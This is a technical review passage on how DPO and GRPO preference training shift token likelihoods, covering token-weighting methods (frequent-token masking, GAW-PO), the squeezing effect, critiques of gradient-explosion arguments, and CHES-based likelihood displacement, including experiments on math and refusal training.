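### Weighting tokens after the solutions diverge

A mask changes DPO's behavior only if it treats tokens differently where the two solutions do not simply repeat each other. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removes common tokens from the margin wherever they occur. On the chat dataset HH-RLHF, 69 kinds of token made up 55.1 percent of all response tokens and 85.9 percent of the tokens shared by the two answers in a pair. They include words like "the" and "of", punctuation marks and line breaks. The overlap between two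 ordinary chat answers is therefore mostly tokens that have little to do with why a rater preferred one of them.

To check this, Saini and colleagues had an existing reward model rank full and edited answers, then compared its rankings with the human labels. The rankings matched the labels 67.8 percent of the time for full answers. Agreement fell to 61.4 percent when they deleted the frequent tokens and to 56.7 percent when they deleted the same number of random tokens. When they kept only the frequent tokens, agreement was 51.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

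The mask lowered the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at every measured DPO checkpoint and raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7 to 52.8 percent. A lower cosine makes a joint decline less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the relative lengths of the gradients also matter. Saini and colleagues point out that masked tokens can still gain or lose probability through the shared parameters.

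These tests used chat benchmarks, and the method may not work for mathematics. Digits and equals signs are common in mathematical solutions, so a mask based on frequency could remove the tokens that contain the error. Matching tokens by identity has a similar weakness. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic example in which the wrong operand is 2 and the correct solution also contains a 2, but in another place. Matching by identity alone would treat the wrong 2 as shared text and protect it.

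GAW-PO therefore compares gradients, the quantities that appear in the entanglement formula. For each token of the rejected answer, it computes the inner product $s_t$ between that token's gradient and the gradient of the chosen answer. It does the same with the average gradient of all chosen answers in the dataset and keeps the larger value. A high value means that pushing this token down would also push down the chosen answer or preferred answers in general. The token's weight in the rejected answer's reward is

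$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

so tokens whose suppression would do the most collateral damage get the smallest weights. Computing a full gradient for every token would be too expensive, so Dutulescu and colleagues use a small set of added parameters as a stand-in. They calculate the weights once, before training.

When used to train a 7B Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 general preference pairs, GAW-PO scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DPO and 0.65 points higher than the best of the other methods across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The difference was greater at low $\beta$, where DPO degraded sharply and GAW-PO kept improving.

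The method may also help for reasons other than choosing the right tokens. The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A token whose gradient is unrelated to that of the chosen answer gets 0.5, whereas DPO would give it 1. The method therefore weakens the overall push on the rejected answer by roughly half. It also stops the upward and downward pushes on shared beginnings from cancelling, because tokens in the chosen answer keep a weight of 1. A shared token with a weight of 0.3 on the rejected side gets a net upward push of 0.7, which acts much like an added SFT loss on the shared text. Both side effects could help keep chosen answers likely at a low $\beta$, even if the gradients did not identify the right tokens.

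### Whether DPO finds the faulty token

All these methods assume that DPO needs help in working out which tokens make a solution wrong, a problem known as credit assignment. Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO can solve it without help. The implicit reward of a solution is a sum over its tokens, and each token contributes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

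They prove that rewards of this form can express any set of token-level rewards, up to differences that affect neither the best model nor the preferences between whole answers. A DPO model could therefore represent the right credit for every token, but the proof doesn't show that training on labels for whole answers will find it.

Rafailov and colleagues' evidence for this is qualitative. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. When they colored each token by its reward, the two false details stood out and the rest changed little. They call for larger studies and suggest that the ability to single out wrong tokens could be useful for code and reasoning.

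Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, made the same kind of picture for math solutions containing errors. One error was writing "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4), and another was stating that 101 equals 5$k$ for $k$ = 20. In all five examples they show, the error tokens stood out under a model trained with their own method but not under the model trained with plain DPO.

The pictures don't settle the question, because both groups chose their examples and neither counted how often the lowest-reward token was the faulty one. Both also state that darker colors mean higher rewards. If that's right, training made the highlighted errors more likely, so it's unclear whether highlighting an error means penalizing it. Still, five failures in mathematics are enough to show that credit assignment on summaries does not transfer reliably to reasoning. An inflated salary directly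 contradicts the post, while 4 × (12 − 4) is valid arithmetic based on a misreading of the problem.

DPO's task is easier when two solutions differ in only one number, because the signal is already concentrated there. In the earlier example, the number widened the gap between the solutions by 2, while each shared token after it added only 0.08. When a model samples two solutions independently, nearly every token differs, and DPO needs many such pairs to identify which differences go with wrong answers.

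Step-Controlled DPO applies this by building pairs with a long shared beginning. It cuts off a correct solution after a random step and has the model continue with increasing randomness until it reaches a wrong answer. The error must then lie after the cut. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps from 87 solutions with correct answers and found mistakes in only two, so the shared steps are almost always sound. They apply the loss only to the text after the cut, but the shared steps would cancel anyway, so the method amounts to plain DPO on different pairs. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones and compared the result with DPO on a similar number of ordinary pairs, about 30,000 for each model.

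| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, SFT | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Step-Controlled | MATH, SFT | MATH, DPO | MATH, Step-Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, their own SFT | 76.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 |

Adding pairs with shared beginnings improved every score, by 0.3 to 2.2 points over ordinary pairs. The smallest gains are within the noise of a single run, but no result suggests that the shared text did harm. This fits the position-by-position calculation, in which the damage comes from shared tokens after the error. Here the model generated new text after the cut, so the two endings were unlikely to match word for word.

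Plain DPO on ordinary pairs also beat SFT in all six comparisons. One of the three models, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, had lost seven points on GSM8K in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues trained it with a $\beta$ ten times as high and a learning rate one fifth as large, and it gained almost four points.

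## How lowering a wrong solution affects other outputs

When DPO makes a wrong solution less likely, the lost probability has to go to other outputs, most of which appear nowhere in the training data. Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that it goes mainly to whichever output was already most likely. Other outputs, including correct ones, can lose probability at the same time. They call this the squeezing effect.

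### One token pushed down

As in the one-number example, suppose that training directly adjusts the scores, or logits, that softmax turns into token probabilities. If a step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of a wrong token $r$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely token gains most. With a step size of 1 and four possible tokens, the result is:

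| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D (pushed down) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

Token B, which could be the correct continuation, lost almost a third of its probability even though the update did not target it. Token A gained 0.103, but only 0.008 of that came from D, and the rest came from B and C.

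For a small step, a token $i$ that is not itself pushed down loses probability when

$$p_i < \sum_j p_j^2 - p_r$$

The sum is large when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Here the right-hand side is 0.538 − 0.010 = 0.528, so B and C both lose probability. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely token other than $r$ gains probability whatever the distribution.

If A is the wrong token and training lowers its probability instead, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so every other token becomes more likely. A falls to 0.595, while B rises to 0.280 and C to 0.113.

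Lowering unlikely wrong tokens therefore does the most damage. A small $p_r$ makes the inequality easier to satisfy and increases the change in the wrong token's logit, which is 0.99 for D but only 0.30 for A. A model sampling its own solutions would write D at this position about once in a hundred attempts. Another model might write it routinely, so off-policy wrong solutions can contain many tokens that the trained model finds unlikely. This is one proposed reason why on-policy pairs often work better.

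Ren and Sutherland illustrate the difference with a simulated 50-class classifier. When they lowered the probability of the most likely class, that probability went to three other likely classes. When they lowered the probability of a class that started at about 10⁻⁵, the most likely class became more likely and those same three classes became much less likely.

### Contexts that only the wrong solution reaches

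DPO also pushes the correct solution up, which can remove the squeezing effect entirely. If the two solutions are identical up to this position, and the correct one continues with B and the wrong one with D, the two updates together add 1 to B's logit and subtract 1 from D's, as they did for 60 and 50 in the one-number example. B's probability then rises from 0.20 to 0.407. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limit on the squeezing effect.

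Squeezing therefore occurs mainly after the solutions diverge, where the preceding text appears only in the wrong solution. Because the correct solution does not contain that text, squeezing there can change the correct solution's probability only through parameters that the model uses in both contexts.

Ren and Sutherland describe this transfer with a general formula. When training updates the model on a context $u$, the log-probabilities in another context $o$ change by approximately

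$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the trained context. The matrix $K$, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a change in one context carries over to the other. $A$ converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. For example, training a handwritten-digit classifier on a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the network represents the two digits similarly. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

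The four-token example gives a rough estimate of how much transfer would harm a correct solution. Suppose a position in the correct solution has the same four probabilities, and B is the correct token. For a small step, pushing B up directly raises its log-probability by about 1.14 times the step size. A squeeze like the one above, transferred at full strength, lowers it by about 0.33 times the step size. Canceling the direct push would take about 3.5 such squeezes, or 35 at a tenth of the strength. A wrong solution with hundreds of tokens could supply that many, but only if its contexts resemble the correct one and the model favors the same tokens in them.

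If the correct token were A, the same squeezes would make it more likely. So squeezing makes a correct solution less likely where its wording or reasoning differs from the model's first choice. The effect on accuracy depends on whether that first choice leads to the right answer.

### Evidence from chat models

To find out where the probability goes in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of several kinds of answer, including the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences.

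The probability of rephrased chosen answers fell more slowly than that of rephrased rejected answers, although neither appeared in the training data. The formula predicts this if raising or lowering the probability of one answer partly moves similar answers in the same direction. But the chosen answers eventually became less likely too, as did the unrelated text.

The missing probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position of the chosen answer, Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token, whether or not it was the one in the answer. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. Because they measured it along the chosen answer, the rise shows that probability became more concentrated even in contexts where DPO was also pushing up the probability of the chosen tokens.

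SFT also makes a model more confident, so a rise in this sum doesn't prove that the push on rejected answers caused it. Ren and Sutherland provide more direct evidence by running SFT for zero, one or ten passes before DPO, with the same learning rate throughout. The longer the SFT stage, the faster the tracked answers lost likelihood during DPO. They attribute this to SFT concentrating the model's probability and making the rejected answers less likely, both of which strengthen squeezing.

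### Fine-tuning on both answers first

If the problem comes from lowering the probability of answers that are already unlikely, making those answers more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then applied ordinary DPO. They compared this with the usual procedure, which runs SFT on only the chosen answers before DPO, using Qwen1.5-1.8B and HH-RLHF. Two language models judged the answers to about 1,000 test questions.

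| Passes of DPO | Win rate according to GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Win rate according to Claude 3 Haiku (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Before DPO, the model trained on both answers was slightly worse, as expected after training it to imitate rejected answers. After DPO, it did better in every comparison, though one margin was tiny. The other tracked answers lost likelihood more slowly, and the probability the model assigned to its most likely tokens rose less.

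The test did not measure reasoning, and it does not fully isolate squeezing because the extra answers also doubled the SFT data. In mathematics, the same remedy would train a model to write wrong solutions and then rely on DPO to undo that training. It would also be of little use for on-policy pairs, since the model already assigns fairly high probability to its own wrong solutions.

### Whether the gradient explodes

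Another explanation holds that the push on a wrong solution grows without limit as the solution becomes unlikely. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two solutions, $\pi_c$ for the correct one and $\pi_r$ for the wrong one:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_r} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_r}$$

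As $\pi_r$ approaches zero, $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks in proportion to $\pi_r^{\beta}$. For any $\beta$ below 1, this is too slow to offset the division by $\pi_r$, so the derivative with respect to $\pi_r$ goes to infinity while the derivative with respect to the correct solution's probability goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving correct solutions and only suppresses wrong ones. The three "D"s in their title stand for a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, degradation into suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

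But training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts parameters, which determine the logits, and an unlikely token's probability barely responds to its logit. The response is $p(1-p)$, which cancels the factor of $1/p$:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{p} \cdot p\,(1-p) = 1 - p$$

For a token with a probability of 0.01, the first factor is 100 and the second is 0.0099, so the result is 0.99. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the result is still just under 1. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to all the logits at one position has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}$.

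Both pushes weaken as the margin grows, rather than growing with $1/\pi_r$ as the argument assumes. The wrong solution in the first worked example, taken as a whole, had a log-likelihood of −42 before training, so $1/\pi_r$ was already about 10¹⁸. If updates grew with that number, DPO would fail at its first step.

In an appendix to *3D-Properties*, Yan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion for single tokens. They find that the gradients from the two solutions are on the same scale, and concede that DPO may not cause numerical instability there. They maintain that the problem persists over a whole sequence, but give no derivation.

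Unlikely tokens still have larger gradients than likely ones, though the difference is bounded. A wrong solution with many unlikely tokens can therefore outweigh a correct solution that the model already predicts well, but only because the correct solution's gradient is small.

The two accounts also differ on where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues expect it to spread randomly over unseen responses, and in their simulation with ten possible responses, some of it did go to responses outside the data. Ren and Sutherland's measurements on real language models better fit the view that it concentrates on tokens that were already likely.

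#### A loss that stops pushing sooner

Xiao and colleagues designed the InfoPO loss to prevent the supposed explosion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen solution. The second pushes down the rejected solution with a strength equal to the ratio itself, which starts at 1 and drops to 0.007 once the solution's log-likelihood has fallen by 5. Under DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an unchanged chosen solution, the same fall would have reduced the factor $\sigma(-m)$ only from 0.5 to 0.38. InfoPO therefore does largely stop pushing down solutions that training has already suppressed, even though the explosion it was meant to prevent doesn't occur.

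Xiao and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured their accuracy on GSM8K. Mistral-7B scored 32.1 percent with InfoPO and 21.8 percent with DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 49.1 and 38.7 percent. With answers sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, the scores were 69.8 and 49.8 percent. However, CPO, a preference loss with an added NLL term, scored 33.1, 46.9 and 67.4 percent in the same three tests. The first term of InfoPO's loss is also an NLL term, so most of InfoPO's advantage over DPO may come from that term rather than from the gentler treatment of rejected answers.

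### Likely and unlikely solutions in mathematics

The experiments in *3D-Properties* are more informative about mathematics than its gradient argument is. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on pairs of solutions to 5,826 MATH problems. The chosen solutions came from either the dataset or the 33B model, and the rejected ones from either the 33B model or a 7B Qwen model. For the Baichuan solutions, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight attempts.

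GPT-4 also graded the trained models' solutions to 2,000 MATH problems and to the 1,072 problems in SuperCLUE-Math, a separate test set. The table shows the share it graded as having a correct answer.

| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | 13B, MATH (%) | 13B, SuperCLUE (%) | 33B, MATH (%) | 33B, SuperCLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 12.2 | 58.8 | 36.5 | 84.4 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 14.4 | 64.6 | 37.5 | 86.6 |
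| Dataset | Baichuan | 9.2 | 61.8 | 36.6 | 79.0 |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 12.8 | 57.0 | 37.3 | 84.9 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 9.3 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 85.8 |

Pairs written entirely by the Baichuan model gave the best result in three of the four columns and improved on the starting model in all four. These pairs were strictly on-policy only for the 33B model, which assigned the tokens in these solutions an average probability of about 0.70, compared with about 0.40 for the 13B model.

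If training against unlikely wrong solutions were the main cause of harm, replacing Baichuan's rejected solutions with Qwen's should lower accuracy. The 13B model assigned Qwen's tokens an average probability of only 0.18, and the switch lowered its accuracy by about eight points on SuperCLUE but less than one point on MATH, averaged over the two sources of chosen solutions. The 33B model also assigned Qwen's solutions much lower probabilities than its own, yet the switch slightly raised its average accuracy on both tests. Yan and colleagues also don't report checking that Qwen's solutions were wrong, so training may have penalized some correct ones.

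The source of the chosen solutions had a more consistent effect. Using the dataset's solutions instead of Baichuan's lowered average accuracy by three to four points in three columns and made no difference in the fourth. Unlikely negatives alone therefore can't explain the off-policy penalty in this experiment.

Yan and colleagues attribute the success of the all-Baichuan pairs to the slow decline in the likelihood of the rejected solutions. In the 13B model, the log-likelihood of these solutions fell by 0.06 per token, compared with 0.12 to 0.31 in the other three runs. But the run with the next-slowest decline, which used the dataset and Qwen pairs, had the lowest SuperCLUE score. The chosen solutions fit the usual explanation even less well. Their likelihood fell in the all-Baichuan run, where accuracy rose most, and increased most in the run with the lowest SuperCLUE score.

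### Negatives that are too easy

A wrong solution that the model would almost never write is sometimes called an easy negative. DPO's factor $\sigma(-m)$ is poorly suited to easy negatives for two reasons. First, every margin starts at zero, so even a very unlikely rejected solution starts with the same factor of 0.5 as any other. Second, the factor declines slowly. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the chosen solution's probability unchanged, the rejected solution must become about 10²⁰ times less likely before the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

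Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, propose a weight based on the rejected answer's current likelihood. They multiply its log-ratio in the DPO margin by

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. An answer far below the threshold gets a weight near zero, even if it was there before training started.

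One study compared its method with standard DPO on models that describe images. After standard DPO, the most likely token often had more than 80 percent of the probability, compared with 50 to 60 percent under the study's method. DPO also moved the model's output probabilities about three times as far from their starting values as the study's method did. These results fit the squeezing effect, although the experiment did not involve mathematical reasoning.

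The ablations partly support the focus on easy negatives. When Zhang and colleagues stopped filtering out extremely easy negatives, the caption score fell from 142.6 to 137.4, and accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 74.6 to 73.4 percent. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the caption score by only 1.1 points and MMMU accuracy by only 1.0. Leaving out a modified SFT stage, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident before DPO, lowered them by 5.0 and 2.8 points. The starting distribution thus seems to matter at least as much as the weight on each negative.

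Weakening the downward push on the rejected solution too much can also reduce output quality. Yan and colleagues tried separate values of $\beta$ for the two solutions. Lowering the rejected solution's value from 0.1 to 0.08 raised the 33B model's accuracy by only 0.5 points on MATH and 0.1 on SuperCLUE. In a poetry task, quality improved as the value fell to about 0.08, then declined as it fell further. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward and downward parts of DPO's updates and suggests that the downward part may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

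The choice may also differ from token to token within one wrong solution. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled solutions to each problem. Ren's method scores the tokens of wrong solutions by their influence on correct ones and identifies those that training should not penalize. Penalizing only the remaining tokens improved average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

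## Similar internal representations and falling likelihood

A network turns text into vectors before it predicts the next token, so two solutions that share few words can have similar vectors. Edit distance does not measure this similarity, which Razin and colleagues argue drives likelihood displacement under DPO. Their experiments used chat and safety data, but other researchers have since looked for a similar effect in models learning mathematics.

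### Hidden embeddings and unembeddings

At each position, the network condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. Training can therefore make a token more likely by changing $W_z$ or by moving $h$ towards $W_z$.

In a real network, all hidden embeddings depend on the same parameters. Razin and colleagues simplify this by letting training adjust each embedding freely, as if it were a parameter itself, and they consider only very small steps. For one prompt with a one-token chosen answer $c$ and a one-token rejected answer $r$, the log-probability of the chosen token then changes in proportion to

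$$(1 - p_c + p_r)\,\|h\|^2 + \langle W_c - \bar W,\; W_c - W_r\rangle$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the two tokens' probabilities and $\bar W$ is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by probability.

The $\|h\|^2$ term comes from updating the unembeddings. It has the same factor as the correct number's gain in the one-number example, and it can't be negative. If $h$ stayed fixed, the chosen token could never lose probability. Ren and Sutherland's single-token analysis keeps $h$ fixed, so Razin and colleagues conclude that the squeezing effect can't fully explain displacement.

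The inner product arises because DPO moves $h$ along $W_c - W_r$. When the two unembeddings are similar, subtracting one from the other cancels most of each, and what remains may point towards a third token. Suppose there are only three tokens, with made-up unembeddings, and $h$ is (0, 0.35). The last three columns give changes in log-probability per unit of step size.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | From moving $h$ | From updating unembeddings | Total |
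|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 2) | 0.4 | −0.40 | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 2) | 0.4 | −1.40 | −0.12 | −1.52 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | 0.2 | +3.60 | 0 | +3.60 |

The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (−1, 0), which points towards "Yes". Moving $h$ in that direction lowers the likelihood of "Never" most, so the loss improves, but "No" also becomes less likely and "Yes" becomes more likely. Real unembeddings can have the same problem. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length only 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

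### One prompt and one-word answers

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement, such as that important goals sometimes require doing bad things. After one pass of SFT on one-word answers, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They did this for ten random prompts per word pair and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

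The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column compares the end of training with the start. A dash means the chosen word was rarely or never among the three words whose probability rose most.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | Largest fall | Gainers with a different meaning | Chosen word, start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
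| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

Llama's probability for the chosen word fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Displacement was catastrophic in the three rows of the table where the chosen and rejected words meant nearly the same thing. For instance, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" shifted probability towards "Yes".

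But the catastrophic shifts did not last. The probability of OLMo's "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps, yet by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front. In four of the six rows, the chosen word ended above its starting probability, so it had fallen only from a peak reached during training. The swing was even larger in a Llama model trained without SFT, where the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero, mostly in favor of "certain", and had recovered by step 100.

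These runs show that likelihood can fall without shared wording, many competing pairs or prior SFT. It also fell under IPO, whose target margin is finite.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the chosen solution's tokens, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected solution. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

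$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

This is the gradient entanglement formula for the chosen solution, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. The inner product again represents how much lowering the rejected solution's likelihood also lowers the chosen solution's, and the squared norm represents how much training on the chosen solution raises its own likelihood. A higher score therefore predicts a larger drop in the chosen solution's likelihood. Computing the score takes only a forward pass.

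Suppose a correct solution has two tokens, predicted from the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), with a squared norm of 5. A wrong solution with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the sum (1, 1). The inner product of the two sums is 3, so the score is 3 − 5 = −2, which predicts little displacement. If the wrong solution is twice as long with the same average embedding, its sum is (2, 2), the inner product is 6 and the score rises to +1.

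So the score depends on length as well as similarity. A normalized version divides the inner product by the product of the two solutions' lengths, and divides the squared norm by the square of the chosen solution's length. Both wrong solutions then score −0.5.

CHES also simplifies the theory behind it. The exact formula weights each pair of token positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which compares the model's prediction errors at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that over 69 percent of these coefficients were positive on average and set all of them to 1. But where the model predicts a token with near certainty, its error and the true coefficient are close to zero. Mathematical solutions contain a lot of such predictable text, so CHES may overstate the influence of that text.

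### Ranking preference pairs

Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another chat dataset, by CHES score. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. The chosen answers became more likely in the low-scoring groups and much less likely in the high-scoring ones.

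Neither edit distance nor the inner product of the two answers' last hidden embeddings predicted displacement. In groups selected by either measure, the chosen answers nearly always became more likely. However, independently written chat answers are rarely near copies of each other, so this is a weak test of whether edit distance would predict displacement for minimally corrected mathematics solutions.

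Length may explain part of CHES's success. Over 99 percent of the inner products between embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected answer usually raises the CHES score. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected answers. Ranking pairs by length difference alone would have been a useful comparison.

One of Llama's ten highest-scoring pairs contained two solutions to a word problem about the price of two birdhouses. The chosen solution reaches the right answer in 210 tokens, while the rejected one uses 425 tokens on unnecessary proportions. Pan and colleagues also paired shorter chosen solutions with longer rejected ones throughout their dataset, and both solutions usually became less likely. They did not report CHES scores, but the score would predict this result.

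### Teaching a model to refuse

A larger experiment shows that displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from the model they were about to train. They labeled refusals as preferred over compliant responses and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals.

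DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Razin and colleagues tried three remedies: adding an NLL term, keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and using human-labeled pairs in which other models wrote one refusal and one harmful response.

| Training | Chosen log-likelihood, Gemma | Chosen log-likelihood, Llama | Refusal rate |
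|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5 percent | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the NLL term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering produced more refusals than the NLL term did, even though the chosen refusals still became much less likely. The likelihood of the training answers poorly predicted the model's behavior. Presumably, more of the lost probability went to other refusals.

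The filtered set had about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so those models also received far less training. Training on a random 5 percent of the pairs would separate the benefit of choosing good pairs from the benefit of stopping early. When Razin and colleagues kept more than 15 percent of the pairs, refusal rates fell again.

Most of the pairs that the filter removed contained two refusals or two harmful responses. Training on either type alone also lowered refusal rates. Reasoning pairs that match a correct solution with an incorrect one always differ in correctness, so they correspond to the pairs that the filter tended to keep. Pan and colleagues' recipe is an exception because it sometimes pairs a short correct solution with a longer correct one.

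### Lazy likelihood displacement in mathematics

The closest tests on mathematics use the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. With a reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, GRPO amounts to preference training between the two groups. If seven of eight solutions are correct, it pushes the wrong one's likelihood down seven times as hard as it pushes each correct one's up.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that a GRPO update often raised the likelihood of correct solutions only slightly or lowered it. They call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. For each problem, they sampled eight solutions, made a single update, measured the change in likelihood and reset the model. With a 1.5B DeepSeek model, the likelihood of correct solutions fell on a substantial share of AIME problems,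 while with two Qwen models it mostly rose very slightly on MATH.

Removing the push against wrong solutions made the gains several times larger on many of the worst-affected problems. The wrong solutions to these problems were often nearly correct, or had the right answer in the wrong format, which fits the idea that similar solutions interfere with each other.

Deng and colleagues also extended CHES to groups, keeping the coefficients that the original score sets to 1. Among 57 problems for the DeepSeek model, five of the ten with the highest scores were also among the ten with the smallest gains. Among 47 problems for a Qwen mathematics model, six of the ten were. A random ranking would match about two. The score therefore helps identify mathematics problems with small gains, at least over one update.

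Their remedy, like Ren's method for GRPO, reduces the penalty on the most harmful tokens in wrong solutions. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

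The gains are small and depend heavily on small tests. The 3B model's advantage came almost entirely from the AMC and AIME, where one problem is worth 2.5 and 3.3 points respectively, and the model scored one point lower on MATH500. Ordinary GRPO also improved the Qwen mathematics model by 22 points, so lazy displacement did not stop that model from learning. Completely removing the penalty on wrong solutions lowered its score by 1.3 points.

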